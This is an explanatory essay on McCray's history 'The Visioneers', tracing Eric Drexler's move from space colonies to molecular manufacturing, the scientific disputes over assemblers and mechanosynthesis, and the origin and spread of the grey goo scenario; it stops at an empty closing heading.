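# W. Patrick McCray on Eric Drexler, Engines of Creation and molecular nanotechnology

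## From space colonies to molecules: Drexler's path as McCray tells it

K. Eric Drexler is an American engineer who has argued since the early 1980s that people could learn to build things molecule by molecule. Programmable machines measured in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) would guide molecules into place, so that a product's atoms would be where its designer wanted them. Drexler came to call this molecular manufacturing, though many writers call it molecular nanotechnology. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) brought the idea to a wide audience. The word "nanotechnology" has since come to include a lot of more conventional chemistry, physics and materials research, most of which has little to do with machines that build things.

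Drexler worked on space colonies before he turned to molecules. The historian W. Patrick McCray connects the two careers in *The Visioneers* (2013), which follows Drexler and the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill, who campaigned for cities in orbit. McCray coined the title from "visionary" and "engineer".

McCray, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had already written histories of giant telescopes and of the amateurs who tracked the first satellites before he wrote *The Visioneers*. His faculty page, *W. Patrick McCray*, lists two prizes for the book, from the History of Science Society and the American Astronautical Society. He based it on interviews with the people involved and on privately held letters and papers. *UC Santa Barbara History Professor's Book Elucidates, Celebrates 'Visioneers'* (Leachman, 2013) reported that the university's Center for Nanotechnology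 in Society paid for the research. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency that also funds mainstream nanoscale research, supported the centre from 2006 to 2016, and McCray was one of the centre's principal investigators.

The funding did not turn the book against Drexler. The physicist Richard Jones, who has published a technical critique of Drexler's ideas, reviewed the book in Soft Machines' *New Dawn Fades?*. He thought the chapters on how scientists received nanotechnology kept too close to Drexler's own view of events, but he had no such complaint about the earlier chapters, which trace Drexler's project to the space movement.

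### The Limits to Growth and O'Neill's answer

McCray's story starts in March 1972, when the Club of Rome, an association of businessmen, politicians and scientists, presented *The Limits to Growth*. For this study, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a computer model of the world's population, industry and resources. As the science writer Jon Turney (2013) summarizes it in *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, population and consumption grew exponentially in the model but resources could not, leading to ecological and economic collapse by the middle of the twenty-first century.

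The Club of Rome warned that without strict regulation, technical fixes would only delay the collapse, as Distillations' *A Future without Limits* points out. Engineers had particular reason to take this personally. The remedies under discussion were political. McCray's 2012 essay *California Dreamin'* mentions a steady-state economy, controls on population growth and perhaps curbs on individual freedom. O'Neill believed that such thinking led to totalitarianism, according to *The Conquest of the Future*, Brian Doherty's review of the book in Reason.

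The argument also had a gap that an engineer could try to exploit. A forecast of this kind holds only if other conditions stay the same, and Turney sees two ways to change them: leave the planet, or use some radically new technology on Earth. O'Neill chose the first, while Drexler tried both in turn.

The forecast they set out to defeat was immediately attacked by scientists and economists for its methods. Jones, writing four decades later, points out that population growth had already stopped being exponential in the late 1960s, though nobody noticed at the time, and that rising prices generally push people to find more of a scarce resource or a substitute for it. He adds that prices have not had this effect for greenhouse gases. A reader who had taken a seminar with the model's builders replied under the review that larger reserves merely postpone the collapse, because the problem is the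 long delay between an action and its effects. That reply has some force against O'Neill's proposal, which was roughly to escape the model by finding more raw material.

O'Neill began working on his answer before the report came out. In 1969 he asked his best physics students at Princeton whether the surface of a planet was the right place for a growing technological civilisation. He came to think not. Lifting people and goods off even a small planet like Mars takes a great deal of energy, so he proposed building large, rotating, sealed habitats in open space, with their own farms and weather, from material mined on the Moon or the asteroids. Thousands of people would live in each, running factories and solar power stations that would beam energy to Earth. He estimated that the first colony would cost about $30 billion, compared with roughly $25 billion for the Apollo programme. McCray notes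 that this estimate relied on several optimistic assumptions, including NASA's own cost projections.

The idea quickly drew attention. A small meeting at Princeton in May 1974 made the front page of the *New York Times*, and the following summer Stanford University and NASA's Ames Research Center hosted O'Neill and some thirty others for a longer study. Two admirers, Keith Henson and Carolyn Meinel, started the L5 Society in Tucson, Arizona, to campaign for the colonies. They named it after one of the Lagrange points, where the gravity of the Earth and the Moon allows an object to keep its position relative to both. The society never had more than about 5,000 members, most of them single men under thirty-five. Doherty objects that an early colony would have restricted its residents far more than anything the Club of Rome wanted to impose on Earth, and he thinks McCray should have raised this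 objection.

### Drexler's work on space

Drexler, born in Alameda, California, in 1955, disliked the talk of limits as much as O'Neill did. When he applied to MIT in 1973, he wrote that he wanted to investigate space colonies. As an undergraduate he worked as O'Neill's research assistant, took part in the early conferences on space manufacturing and helped to organise the L5 Society, whose board he later joined. Stewart Brand, the publisher of the *Whole Earth Catalog* and an early backer of O'Neill, printed two of Drexler's essays in a 1977 book on space colonies. In one, Drexler predicted, "I probably won't die on this planet."

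Much of Drexler's work concerned moving matter. He helped O'Neill build a prototype of the mass driver, an electromagnetic catapult that was to supply the colonies with lunar soil. Coils along a track switch on one after another and accelerate a bucket until it releases its load fast enough to leave the Moon. O'Neill worked out the dimensions and power needs and concluded that engineers could build one with equipment that existed or soon would. His calculation assumed a working outpost on the Moon and better superconducting wire.

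Drexler also wrote about mining asteroids, whose gravity is almost nil, so hauling metal away takes little energy. His most developed engineering work from these years, though, was a solar sail. Light carries momentum, so sunlight pushes on whatever reflects it. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the push on a perfect mirror one kilometre square is only about nine newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. But the push is continuous and uses no fuel, so a craft with a large enough sail could in time reach hundreds of thousands of miles an hour.

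The idea was decades old by then. The physicist Richard Garwin had published the calculations in 1958, and in 1976 the head of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed a sail-driven mission to Halley's Comet, but inflation and budget deficits ended the plan. Drexler wrote his master's thesis, finished in 1979, on solar sails. The force on a sail depends on its area, and a lighter sail accelerates faster, so the film has to be extremely thin. McCray (2015) writes in *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing* that the thesis covered the best materials, a machine small enough to fit in the space shuttle that would make metal film in orbit, a way to rig the pieces into a sail a few kilometres across, and a method of steering it. Drexler made some small pieces of the film in an MIT laboratory, and in 1980 he filed for a patent.

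Drexler later called this kind of work exploratory engineering, meaning "designing things that we can't yet build". Conventional engineers design a particular thing in order to build it soon, while exploratory engineers claim only that physical law allows their design and that the calculations support it. McCray applies the term to the sail and points out that by January 2015 the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, was preparing to launch a small one. This is somewhat encouraging for the method, but a small sail confirms physics that Garwin had already worked out. It would not test Drexler's own contribution, which was the kilometres-wide sail and the factory in orbit.

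### What makes a visioneer

McCray bases his concept on these two careers. In the 2012 essay he explains that he lacked a good word for people who did more than armchair futurists but did not behave like ordinary engineers. He defines a visioneer as someone who imagines a whole society altered by a technology, where another inventor might imagine a faster aeroplane. The visioneer also does detailed design studies, seeks money, and tries to win over the public and policymakers. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Visioneers* (2013) adds, from the book, that this last task includes forming a community of supporters and then protecting and promoting the vision.

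O'Neill clearly fits the definition. He proposed space colonies as a new home for humanity, calculated payloads and life support, testified before Congress, and talked about colonies on Johnny Carson's television show. In *The Visioneers*, a review for the National Space Society, Brusso (2013) says that his public promotion of the idea separates O'Neill from other scientists of the period who favoured space travel.

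Drexler is a less even case, because he satisfies all of McCray's conditions but hardly all at once. In his space work the engineering was solid and he promoted it, first to fellow members of L5 and later, in 1982, to the readers of *Smithsonian* magazine, but the vision was largely O'Neill's. Once he moved to molecules, he had a vision of his own and soon a much larger audience, but the engineering lagged. McCray calls his early writings on the subject long on enthusiastic ideas and short on scientific detail. Drexler supplied much more detail in a technical book in 1992.

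Turney doubts that the word picks out a new kind of actor. "The category is fuzzy," he writes. O'Neill and Drexler had rather different careers, and other candidates come to mind too easily. McCray mentions Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of the computer interface, but nearly all of Engelbart's ideas are now in daily use, so he fits poorly with O'Neill and Drexler, whose grand projects never materialised. Turney says that many people who build technology have visionary moments, and that progress also needs people who do a lot of routine research.

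McCray asks readers to judge visioneers in the context of their time and not by how far they succeeded, so Engelbart's success is no reason to leave him out. The definition requires detailed design work, which excludes pure futurists, and a public campaign, which excludes engineers who stay in the laboratory. It doesn't specify how much of each is enough. McCray adds that visioneers tended to work outside the usual channels of research funding, though O'Neill, a Princeton professor with some NASA money, fits this only loosely. The word "visioneer" works better for something people do than for a type of person, since someone can visioneer for ten years and then stop. McCray himself uses it as a verb.

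McCray means "visioneer" only partly as a compliment. Visioneers "want to find the one thing that's going to fix the problem", he told Leachman, and he thought this was perhaps not the best way to approach society's problems. He thinks they are valuable because they mark out what might be possible, so more cautious scientists have to either explain why it isn't or investigate.

### The turn to molecules

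Drexler's interest in machines too small to see grew partly out of his designs for sails kilometres wide. According to Distillations, his work on ultra-thin metal film for the sails led him to think about new methods of manufacture. Jones reads the book as showing that Drexler wanted a powerful nanotechnology because it would provide what people needed to flourish in space. On that reading, he was still pursuing O'Neill's project when he changed subject, and was looking for better tools for it.

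In the 2012 essay, McCray dates the change to the late 1970s and names three influences: microelectronics, protein engineering and a talk by the physicist Richard Feynman. Chipmakers were producing ever smaller components from the top down, by depositing layers of material and carving them away. Drexler proposed instead to assemble devices from atoms up. Proteins offered a starting point. These chain molecules fold into definite shapes, and living cells use them as working parts. If chemists could learn to design new proteins, they would have a first set of molecular tools for making better ones. Drexler published that argument in 1981.

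Feynman's role in Drexler's path is harder to settle. On 29 December 1959 he gave an after-dinner talk at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", about how small a scale people could write and build on without breaking any law of physics. He imagined mechanical hands that would make smaller hands, which would make even smaller ones, and he spoke of "a billion tiny factories" working simultaneously. These ideas clearly resemble Drexler's, and in a common version of the story, Drexler's came from Feynman's. The Space Review's *The coming era of atomically precise manufacturing and its implications for space* particularly credits the talk with leading from Drexler's space work to nanotechnology.

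Drexler remembers it differently. He told the anthropologist Chris Toumey (2005), in *Apostolic Succession*, that he first came across a mention of the talk in *Physics Today* while looking up references for his 1981 paper. By then he must have had the idea, since he was already writing it up. He was recalling events more than twenty years old, but the published record is consistent with his account. *Physics Today* had discussed Feynman's talk in 1979, and Drexler's paper cites the same reprint credited there. In the book, McCray also seems to favor Drexler's version over the one in his own earlier essay. Doherty reports that it describes Feynman's ideas as largely forgotten when the visioneers revived them independently. Most likely, Drexler got the idea elsewhere, and Feynman gave him a distinguished precedent for it.

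The same doubt applies to the standard history of nanotechnology, which runs from Feynman's talk to the scanning tunnelling microscope. The microscope moves a fine needle over a surface to make a picture of its atoms. Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer of IBM's Zurich laboratory shared the 1986 Nobel Prize in Physics for it. In 1990 two other IBM researchers used such a microscope to spell out the company's name in xenon atoms. In January 2000 President Clinton went to Caltech, invoked Feynman and announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme.

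Toumey checked the first link in this chain. He found only seven citations of the talk in scientific journals from the 1960s and 1970s. Then he wrote to the scientists. Rohrer replied that he and Binnig had not heard of the talk until their microscope was widely accepted. Don Eigler, one of the two who moved the xenon atoms, had read it years before but said it had no influence on the technical side of his work. Toumey's later article, *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* (2008), compares Feynman's possible role to that of Gregor Mendel, who discovered the principles of genetics first but whose successors rediscovered them independently. It also cites McCray's view that the Feynman story is so popular because people like an origin with a lone inventor and a single breakthrough.

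McCray sets the space movement of the 1970s beside this official account as "another part of this history". His version explains much that the official one leaves out, including why Drexler argued from physical possibility and why he knew how to build a following. It does not explain the invention of the microscope, because Binnig and Rohrer filed their patent in September 1980, before Drexler had published anything on molecular engineering. Their colleague Calvin Quate told Toumey that they had only wanted a better way to examine tiny defects in oxides.

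## What Drexler proposed, and whether it could work

Drexler changed his proposal a good deal between 1981 and 1992. His first paper on molecular engineering, published in September 1981, was about designed proteins. *Engines of Creation* (1986) was about programmable robots too small to see, and by 1992 he was describing a factory that would fit on a desk. Critics sometimes attacked one version while he defended another.

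### Proteins as the first tools

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, argued that the chipmakers' top-down approach seemed unable to reach the scale of single atoms. It handles atoms in bulk, and because matter is made of discrete atoms, flaws appear as parts shrink. Living cells instead build from the bottom up, joining small molecules into larger ones. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads a strand of RNA and links amino acids in the order the strand specifies. Some of the resulting proteins cut other molecules, some act as struts, and one set forms a rotary motor that drives bacteria through water.

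Drexler wanted to use designed proteins as the first tools. They would assemble themselves into machines, because proteins with matching surfaces stick to each other in solution. More than fifty protein molecules will form a working ribosome in a test tube this way. A designed machine could then hold two molecules in the right position until they bonded. Proteins need water and moderate temperatures, though, so he wanted the first machines to build a second generation out of tougher material, with strong bonds in all three dimensions. Those machines could work in a near-vacuum or in extreme heat or cold, and could use chemicals too reactive to use in water.

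In 1981 nobody could predict how a protein would fold from its sequence of amino acids. Drexler replied that designers didn't need to predict the fold of every protein, because they could choose sequences that folded predictably. Natural selection requires a protein to fold correctly, but the folding needn't be easy for a chemist to predict. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences, so even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, there would be 10^600 to choose from. This shows that suitable sequences probably exist, though not how to find one. Drexler was nevertheless right that design could come first. By 1988 he could point to alpha-4, a small protein that chemists had designed from scratch while they still couldn't predict how natural proteins fold.

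In the paper, Drexler challenges sceptics to say which step is impossible: designing proteins, making complex machines from them, or using those machines to build better ones. He thought any of these denials would be hard to defend. But even if every step is possible, the whole sequence could take a century or cost more than the result is worth. Richard Jones later made roughly this objection.

### From assemblers to a factory

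*Engines of Creation* (reissued in 2006 as *Engines of Creation 2.0*) called the second-generation machines assemblers. An assembler would make and break bonds as an enzyme does, but follow stored instructions as a ribosome does. It would add a few atoms at a time to the surface of a workpiece. It could build almost anything it had a design for, including more assemblers.

Drexler wrote that "assemblers definitely are feasible" and expected the technology to sweep the world within ten to fifty years. He considered them feasible because molecular machines in cells already perform a range of basic functions, and engineers can combine parts with such functions into complex machines. The first fact is strong evidence that molecular machinery can work, but much weaker evidence for an assembler, because no cell contains a programmable arm that works without water.

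The heading "Universal Assemblers" in *Engines of Creation* encouraged readers to believe that Drexler had promised a machine that could make anything. He later told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that he had proposed no such machine, and he acknowledged in the book that assemblers would be unable to build some possible objects. But the misreading is partly understandable, because he also wrote that assemblers would make it possible to build almost anything "that the laws of nature allow".

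In 1988 Drexler taught a course on molecular nanotechnology at Stanford. The notes grew into a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992). Early versions of some chapters went into his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which he wrote under Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. *Nanosystems* has chapters on heat, friction and radiation damage, and applies the results to bearings, gears, motors and mechanical computers.

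*Nanosystems* also changed the design. Drexler wrote in the 2006 letter that further study had persuaded him that self-copying assemblers were "needlessly complex and inefficient". He had begun to move away from them by 1990, when he wrote that assemblers would mostly build specialised production lines, which would then do the manufacturing. In the 1992 version, the machinery stays in place. Molecular mills, made of belts and rollers, bring molecules together and repeat the same reaction, while programmable arms do the less repetitive work. Larger machines join the resulting blocks into bigger ones until the product is large enough to see.

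Nanoscale arms are expected to be fast because they are small. If two arms move at the same speed, one that is a million times shorter finishes its stroke in a millionth of the time. An ordinary robot arm makes perhaps one movement a second, so a nanoscale arm could make a million. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists this among the book's main claims, along with the assembly of a kilogram of objects in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours.

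A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. A device that places a million atoms a second places 10^10 of them in 10,000 seconds, so placing the whole kilogram in that time takes about 5 × 10^15 devices. Nobody could make that many one at a time, so the factory has to be able to make the parts of another factory, even though none of its machines copies itself.

### How mechanosynthesis works

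Chemists normally let molecules collide at random in a liquid and rely on their shapes and reactivity to produce the right bonds. This works well for many purposes, but if a large molecule has a hundred similar hydrogen atoms on its surface, stirring in another chemical will seldom replace one particular atom. Mechanosynthesis would select that atom by its position.

Drexler described the sequence of steps in 1990. Raw molecules drift through a solution until they stick in binding sites that accept only one kind. Machinery resembling enzymes then attaches each molecule to a small tool and puts it into a reactive state. A conveyor belt carries the loaded tool to an arm, which grips it by a standard handle and presses its tip against the chosen spot on the workpiece. The molecular fragment bonds to that spot and stays there when the arm pulls back, as long as that bond is harder to break than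 its bond to the tool. The empty tool goes back for another load. Each operation adds one or several atoms and may also remove one, so the popular phrase "atom by atom" is only loosely right.

Heat makes any arm this small shake. The size of the shaking depends on the arm's stiffness, meaning how much force it takes to push the tip a given distance out of place. Treat the arm as a spring with stiffness kₛ. A spring displaced by x stores an energy of ½kₛx², and heat supplies an average of ½kT for each direction of motion, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Setting the two equal gives the typical error in position:

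σ = √(kT / kₛ)

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A stiffness of 10 newtons per metre then gives a typical error, σ, of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, or 0.02 nanometres. This is a small fraction of an atom's width, since neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Drexler's ally Robert Freitas uses the same formula and estimates that assemblers could achieve a precision of 0.1 nanometres or better. Laboratory instruments have already reached this precision. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that one team held a microscope probe to within 0.04 nanometres in three dimensions for 100 seconds.

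An arm with a typical error of 0.02 nanometres still makes occasional larger ones. Suppose that a displacement of 0.1 nanometres along one axis, about five times the typical error, ruins a reaction. Random thermal motion exceeds that distance about once in a million tries, so an arm working at a million operations a second would make a mistake about every second. Doubling the arm's stiffness cuts the rate to about four in a trillion. This is one reason Drexler wanted to build from diamond-like materials rather than floppy proteins.

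The calculation addresses a serious worry about heat, but it covers only the position of the tip. Whether the two molecules then form the intended bond depends on their chemistry. The calculation also assumes that a stiff arm already exists, and building the first one may be the hardest part of the project.

### Chemists' first doubts

The science journalist Simson Garfinkel showed Drexler's papers to chemists and physicists, and many of them laughed. Garfinkel reported their objections in *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990), published in *Whole Earth Review*, which printed two replies from Drexler. Robert Silbey, a chemist at MIT, complained that Drexler treated molecules as rigid parts when they vibrate and bend. Drexler answered that all machines vibrate and bend, and that he had calculated the vibrations for assembler arms. The calculation above supports him if the arm is stiff enough.

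Garfinkel himself objected that a lone atom would stick to the arm, and that getting it off might take more energy than the machine had. Drexler replied that the arms would hold reactive molecules on tools rather than pick up loose atoms. Garfinkel then pointed out that cells need a specially shaped protein for nearly every fragment they handle, and asked how a few tools could make a wide variety of products. Drexler said that organic chemists already do this by using a limited set of reactions in different orders. That was a fair answer in principle, but he had no tested set of tools. Freitas and Ralph Merkle published a theoretical study of a set for building diamond in 2008, but according to Rintamaki, no published experiment has directly followed it up.

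Another MIT chemist, Rick Danheiser, singled out a ring of four carbon atoms in Drexler's mechanical computer, a structure that chemists consider highly unstable. Drexler agreed that such rings begin to react with each other at only 25 degrees above absolute zero, but in his machine each ring would be fixed in place and would never meet another. He telephoned Danheiser and reported that the chemist agreed. If so, a machine could use structures that would not survive in a flask.

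Garfinkel complained more generally that if a critic proved one arrangement of atoms unstable, Drexler could propose another. This makes exploratory engineering hard to refute, and Drexler never really answered the complaint. He said that his drawings were only meant to show that machines with certain abilities were possible, and that later engineers would have better designs. That is reasonable for one component, but less convincing for a whole factory that depends on thousands of components nobody has made.

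### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of buckminsterfullerene, made the best-known case against assemblers in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms around the new bond as well as the two that join, so an assembler would need a separate finger to control each atom. In his view, the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space because they would be made of atoms themselves. They would also be sticky, so they often couldn't release an atom in the right place.

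That year, Drexler and several colleagues replied that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a surface can hold one and a single tip can hold the other. Some tips would stick, so designers would have to avoid them. They added that the ribosome builds proteins precisely despite both supposed problems, so neither can be a fundamental barrier.

In December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between Drexler and Smalley. Smalley agreed that the many-fingered machine was impossible and that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But enzymes, he said, work in water, and living things have never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He argued that assemblers could make only the kinds of material that biology makes if they worked in water, and would otherwise need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler answered that the factory in *Nanosystems*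 used neither enzymes nor solvents. Its machinery would guide the reactants and keep unwanted molecules away from them, and water-based machines would be only a step towards it. Smalley was not persuaded, because he thought that pushing two molecules together would usually give the wrong product.

Drexler's case in the argument about fingers was stronger than Smalley's. Smalley's second argument was more useful because it concerned the move from wet machines to dry ones, the least detailed part of Drexler's plan.

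Jones, himself a sceptic, rejected a central part of Smalley's case. Smalley had argued that no robot arm could steer reacting atoms through the vast space of their possible arrangements. In Soft Machines' *If biology is so smart*, Jones replied that this would rule out ordinary chemistry too, since nothing steers the molecules in a flask. The molecules react without steering because the energies of the different arrangements form a landscape. The starting materials lie in one valley and the product in another, and the easiest route runs over a low pass between them. Holding one molecule on a surface removes some of the possible movements and generally makes the route simpler.

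Jones also cited an experiment in which researchers used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to bring two iodobenzene molecules together and join them into biphenyl. He suspected that Smalley's argument would have ruled this out. But he noted that the team worked at 20 kelvin, and that they had to drive the reaction by passing electrons through the tip because bringing the molecules together was not enough.

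*Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation*, published in 2021, builds on the idea of using a surface to help, pointing out that a flat surface can line up the reactants and so do the job of Smalley's fingers. This meets the objection for flat structures, but Drexler's machines need solid, three-dimensional parts.

### Possible, but how hard?

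Jones's own objection is that Drexler's machines would be hard to build. He wrote in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that *Nanosystems* contains no obvious errors and doesn't obviously break any physical law, but leaves many vital components as "black boxes". He thinks Drexler's supporters underestimate the strong forces between surfaces at the nanoscale and the constant jostling of molecules by heat. Both would cause the most trouble for machines that have to work at room temperature in ordinary surroundings. He also saw a large gap in the route to building such machines. Drexler preferred to start with soft, protein-like machines but had no clear way to get from them to hard ones, while Freitas and Merkle wanted to build diamond directly with microscope tips.

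A disagreement about biology underlies this. In 1981 Drexler argued that evolution works by small steps and so misses good designs, which is why animals have no wheels and use bone instead of graphite composite. Jones accepts that evolution misses things at larger scales but thinks it does much better near the molecular scale, because molecular machines were the first problem life had to solve and it has had the longest time to improve them. He would therefore copy the cell's methods in synthetic materials, using flexible parts that exploit random motion. Drexler's best reply is that evolution could not easily have abandoned proteins once everything depended on them. Neither argument shows which approach is easier for people.

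Chris Phoenix, who supported Drexler's programme, replied to Jones that diamond was only one possible material, and that for many uses the choice of chemistry hardly mattered as long as engineers could make parts that behave predictably. The physicist Philip Moriarty objected that the chemistry did matter, because every machine in the scheme depends on individual reactions that work. He seems right, since engineers would need reliable reactions to make predictable parts.

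In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, examined *Nanosystems* during a review of federal nanotechnology research. It considered control over atoms, error rates, speed and energy efficiency. In a passage Drexler quotes, it said these "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". The committee recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to practice. Drexler welcomed the report and has since called its recommendations favourable. They were favourable in that they treated his idea as a subject for research, but the committee did not side with either Drexler or Smalley on whether the factory would perform as Drexler had calculated.

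### The two routes since then

The protein route has advanced most. In AI Prospects' *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechologies*, Drexler admits that protein design went through forty years of "disappointing progress". He credits the later advances to artificial intelligence, including AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, and newer programs that design proteins that have never existed. This partly reverses his 1981 argument. Protein design did begin before anyone could predict natural folds, as he had said it would, but it became powerful only when fold prediction also became powerful.

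A designed protein is still far from being an assembler. It may fold as planned and bind a chosen molecule, but it doesn't follow a list of instructions to place reactive parts one after another on a workpiece. Drexler himself says the remaining chain of developments is long and includes several more generations of materials and devices.

Chemists have made small moving machines by ordinary synthesis, work that won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Site-to-site peptide transport on a molecular platform using a small-molecule robotic arm* (2020) describes one that moves a short chain of amino acids between two sites. Another 2020 paper, *A molecular assembler that produces polymers*, uses Drexler's word "assembler" for a device with a far narrower function. These machines show that one molecule can move or build others, but none is a general-purpose manufacturing arm.

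The most relevant experiment on the direct route dates from 2003. Working in a vacuum at 78 kelvin, a Japanese group removed single silicon atoms from a crystal and put them back, using the tip of an atomic force microscope, which measures the force between its tip and a surface rather than an electric current. Rintamaki considers this proof that Drexler's kind of mechanosynthesis is possible. Moriarty, writing after the experiment, said that nobody had yet demonstrated a single step of the process as *Nanosystems* describes it. They disagree mostly about what counts as a demonstration. The experiment did use mechanical force to break and make chosen bonds, but it moved silicon atoms on a silicon surface, whereas the book's main examples use carbon-based tools to build diamond-like solids.

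Later groups stored a kilobyte of rewritable data in the positions of single atoms and studied ways to stack atoms vertically. Rintamaki, who hopes to see the technology work and planned to repeat the silicon experiment himself, lists five milestones: any mechanosynthesis, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. In his survey, which runs to 2023, only the first is clearly complete. Drexler's 1986 estimate of ten to fifty years runs until 2036.

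## Grey goo and the dangers Drexler described

Assemblers were attractive because they could make more machines, which would let production grow very fast. Drexler thought they were dangerous for the same reason. In chapter 4 of *Engines of Creation*, he worked out how fast the growth could be.

He imagined one replicator, a machine that can copy itself, floating in a bottle of chemicals. He allowed it a billion atoms, several times more than he thought it would need, and a working speed of a million atoms a second. It would therefore copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about a quarter of an hour. If only the original did any copying, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. But each copy also makes copies, so the number doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings there are

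2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

replicators, or as Drexler put it, "over 68 billion". He added that they would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two. The arithmetic holds up. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so the replicators would reach a tonne after about 18 hours and the mass of the Earth after about 38.

Drexler ended the example with the words "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before". A bottle with a kilogram of usable material would run dry after about 15 hours. Ten times as much material would extend the growth by only 55 minutes.

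Drexler pointed out that bacteria double about as quickly under good conditions, and they have not buried the Earth. They run out of food or room, or something eats them. Replicators outside the bottle would face similar limits. They would need energy as well as atoms, and only those near the edge of a growing mass could reach fresh material and keep copying themselves.

Robert Freitas tried to quantify these limits in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000). "Ecophagy" is his word for replicators eating the living world. Converting living matter gives off heat, so people could detect fast replicators by the warming they caused. Freitas estimated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take about 20 months to finish. That is far longer than two days, but the extra time would help only if somebody had a way to stop them.

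### Grey goo in the book

In chapter 4, Drexler described replicators confined to a bottle, and he then imagined using their descendants to build a rocket engine in a vat. In chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction", he considered what replicators could do in the open. He warned that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants and fill the world with inedible foliage. Tough artificial bacteria that ate almost anything could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

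Drexler wrote that people who knew the subject already called this the "gray goo problem". He explained that the replicators did not have to be grey or gooey. The name was a reminder that something could win the competition for survival and still be worth less than "a single species of crabgrass". He concluded that people could not afford certain kinds of accident with replicating assemblers, then turned to artificial intelligence.

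Drexler gave the term "grey goo" only a couple of short paragraphs in *Engines of Creation*, but he wrote more about the danger it describes. A little further on, he compared replicators with nuclear weapons and wrote that destroying all life with replicators "would require only a single speck made of ordinary elements". Readers who feared replicators were responding at least partly to what he wrote.

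They did often misread him about how the disaster would happen. The remark about the speck comes from a passage on how states could use replicators as weapons. Drexler worried much less about accidents. Simple replicators would have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape, so he wrote that containing them "seems no great challenge".

### How the goo spread

Drexler has said that the magazine *Omni* popularised the term "grey goo" in an article of November 1986, the year the book was published. Others exaggerated the scenario as they repeated it. In an undated notice of the book, Frauenfelder described a small blob that turns everything it touches into more goo "until it consumes everything in the universe", whereas Drexler's scenario was limited to the biosphere.

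McCray notes that many magazine articles of the late 1980s and 1990s featured a more benign machine, the "nanobot", which would swim through the bloodstream and fight viruses. Drexler did not use the word "nanobot". Both the benign machine and the destructive one were free-moving and about the size of a germ, so it was easy to imagine one turning into the other.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, became a prominent spokesman for the fear in April 2000, three months after President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. He warned in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might lead to human extinction. Ethical Markets' *Radical Abundance*, a notice of one of Drexler's later books, reports that Joy had read *Engines* and wanted a ban on nanotechnology research. Joy himself used the word "relinquishment", by which he meant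 giving up the most dangerous lines of work. Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* (2002), about a swarm of escaped nanobots that hunts people, then brought the fear to a large audience.

Drexler tried to end the matter in June 2004 by publishing a paper with Chris Phoenix, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", in the journal *Nanotechnology*. The Foresight Institute, the non-profit organisation that he and Christine Peterson had founded in 1986, announced the paper in *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004). Drexler then wrote his own article, *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), in which he called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction".

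Drexler's main argument was that manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators, since the desktop factory described in *Nanosystems* doesn't use them. Such factories could still build more factories, hence the "exponential" in the paper's title. But each would be a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, no more able to move on its own than a printer. Drexler saw no incentive for anyone to develop a runaway replicator, since it would be difficult to build and useless for making things.

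This is a good argument against an accident in ordinary industry, but it is much weaker against people who want to cause harm, since they would have an incentive. Drexler accepted this. He wrote that physical law does not forbid runaway replication, and that the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technology while competing for wealth and military advantage. He had made a similar point in December 2001, when, according to the Foresight Institute, he told a symposium on terrorism about the "extreme downsides" of nanotechnology and criticised researchers who ignored harmful uses.

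Drexler and Phoenix also argued that natural chemicals are too varied for one machine to feed on all of them. The University of Toronto Magazine illustrated this by comparing a dandelion with a lion. This is an objection to omnivorous bacteria, the second of the two threats in chapter 11. It is a weaker objection to the first threat, artificial plants, because they could live on sunlight, air and a few minerals, as real plants do.

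When asked what he would do differently, Drexler said he would have picked "a less appealingly alliterative term" than "grey goo" and described the desktop factory sooner. He would still have written about the risks. In 1986 he feared that people would be so taken with the benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that they would overlook the dangers, so he sketched a worst case. He mentions no hesitation about publishing the idea.

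By 2006 Drexler was less willing to share the blame. In his letter for the anniversary edition, he traced the public's idea of nanotechnology to "a misreading of *Engines*" and pointed out that he had explained how to make replicators "useful but harmless". That explanation does appear in the book, in the same chapter as grey goo. He thought the popular idea of nanotechnology had also turned research funders against him.

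### States and thinking machines

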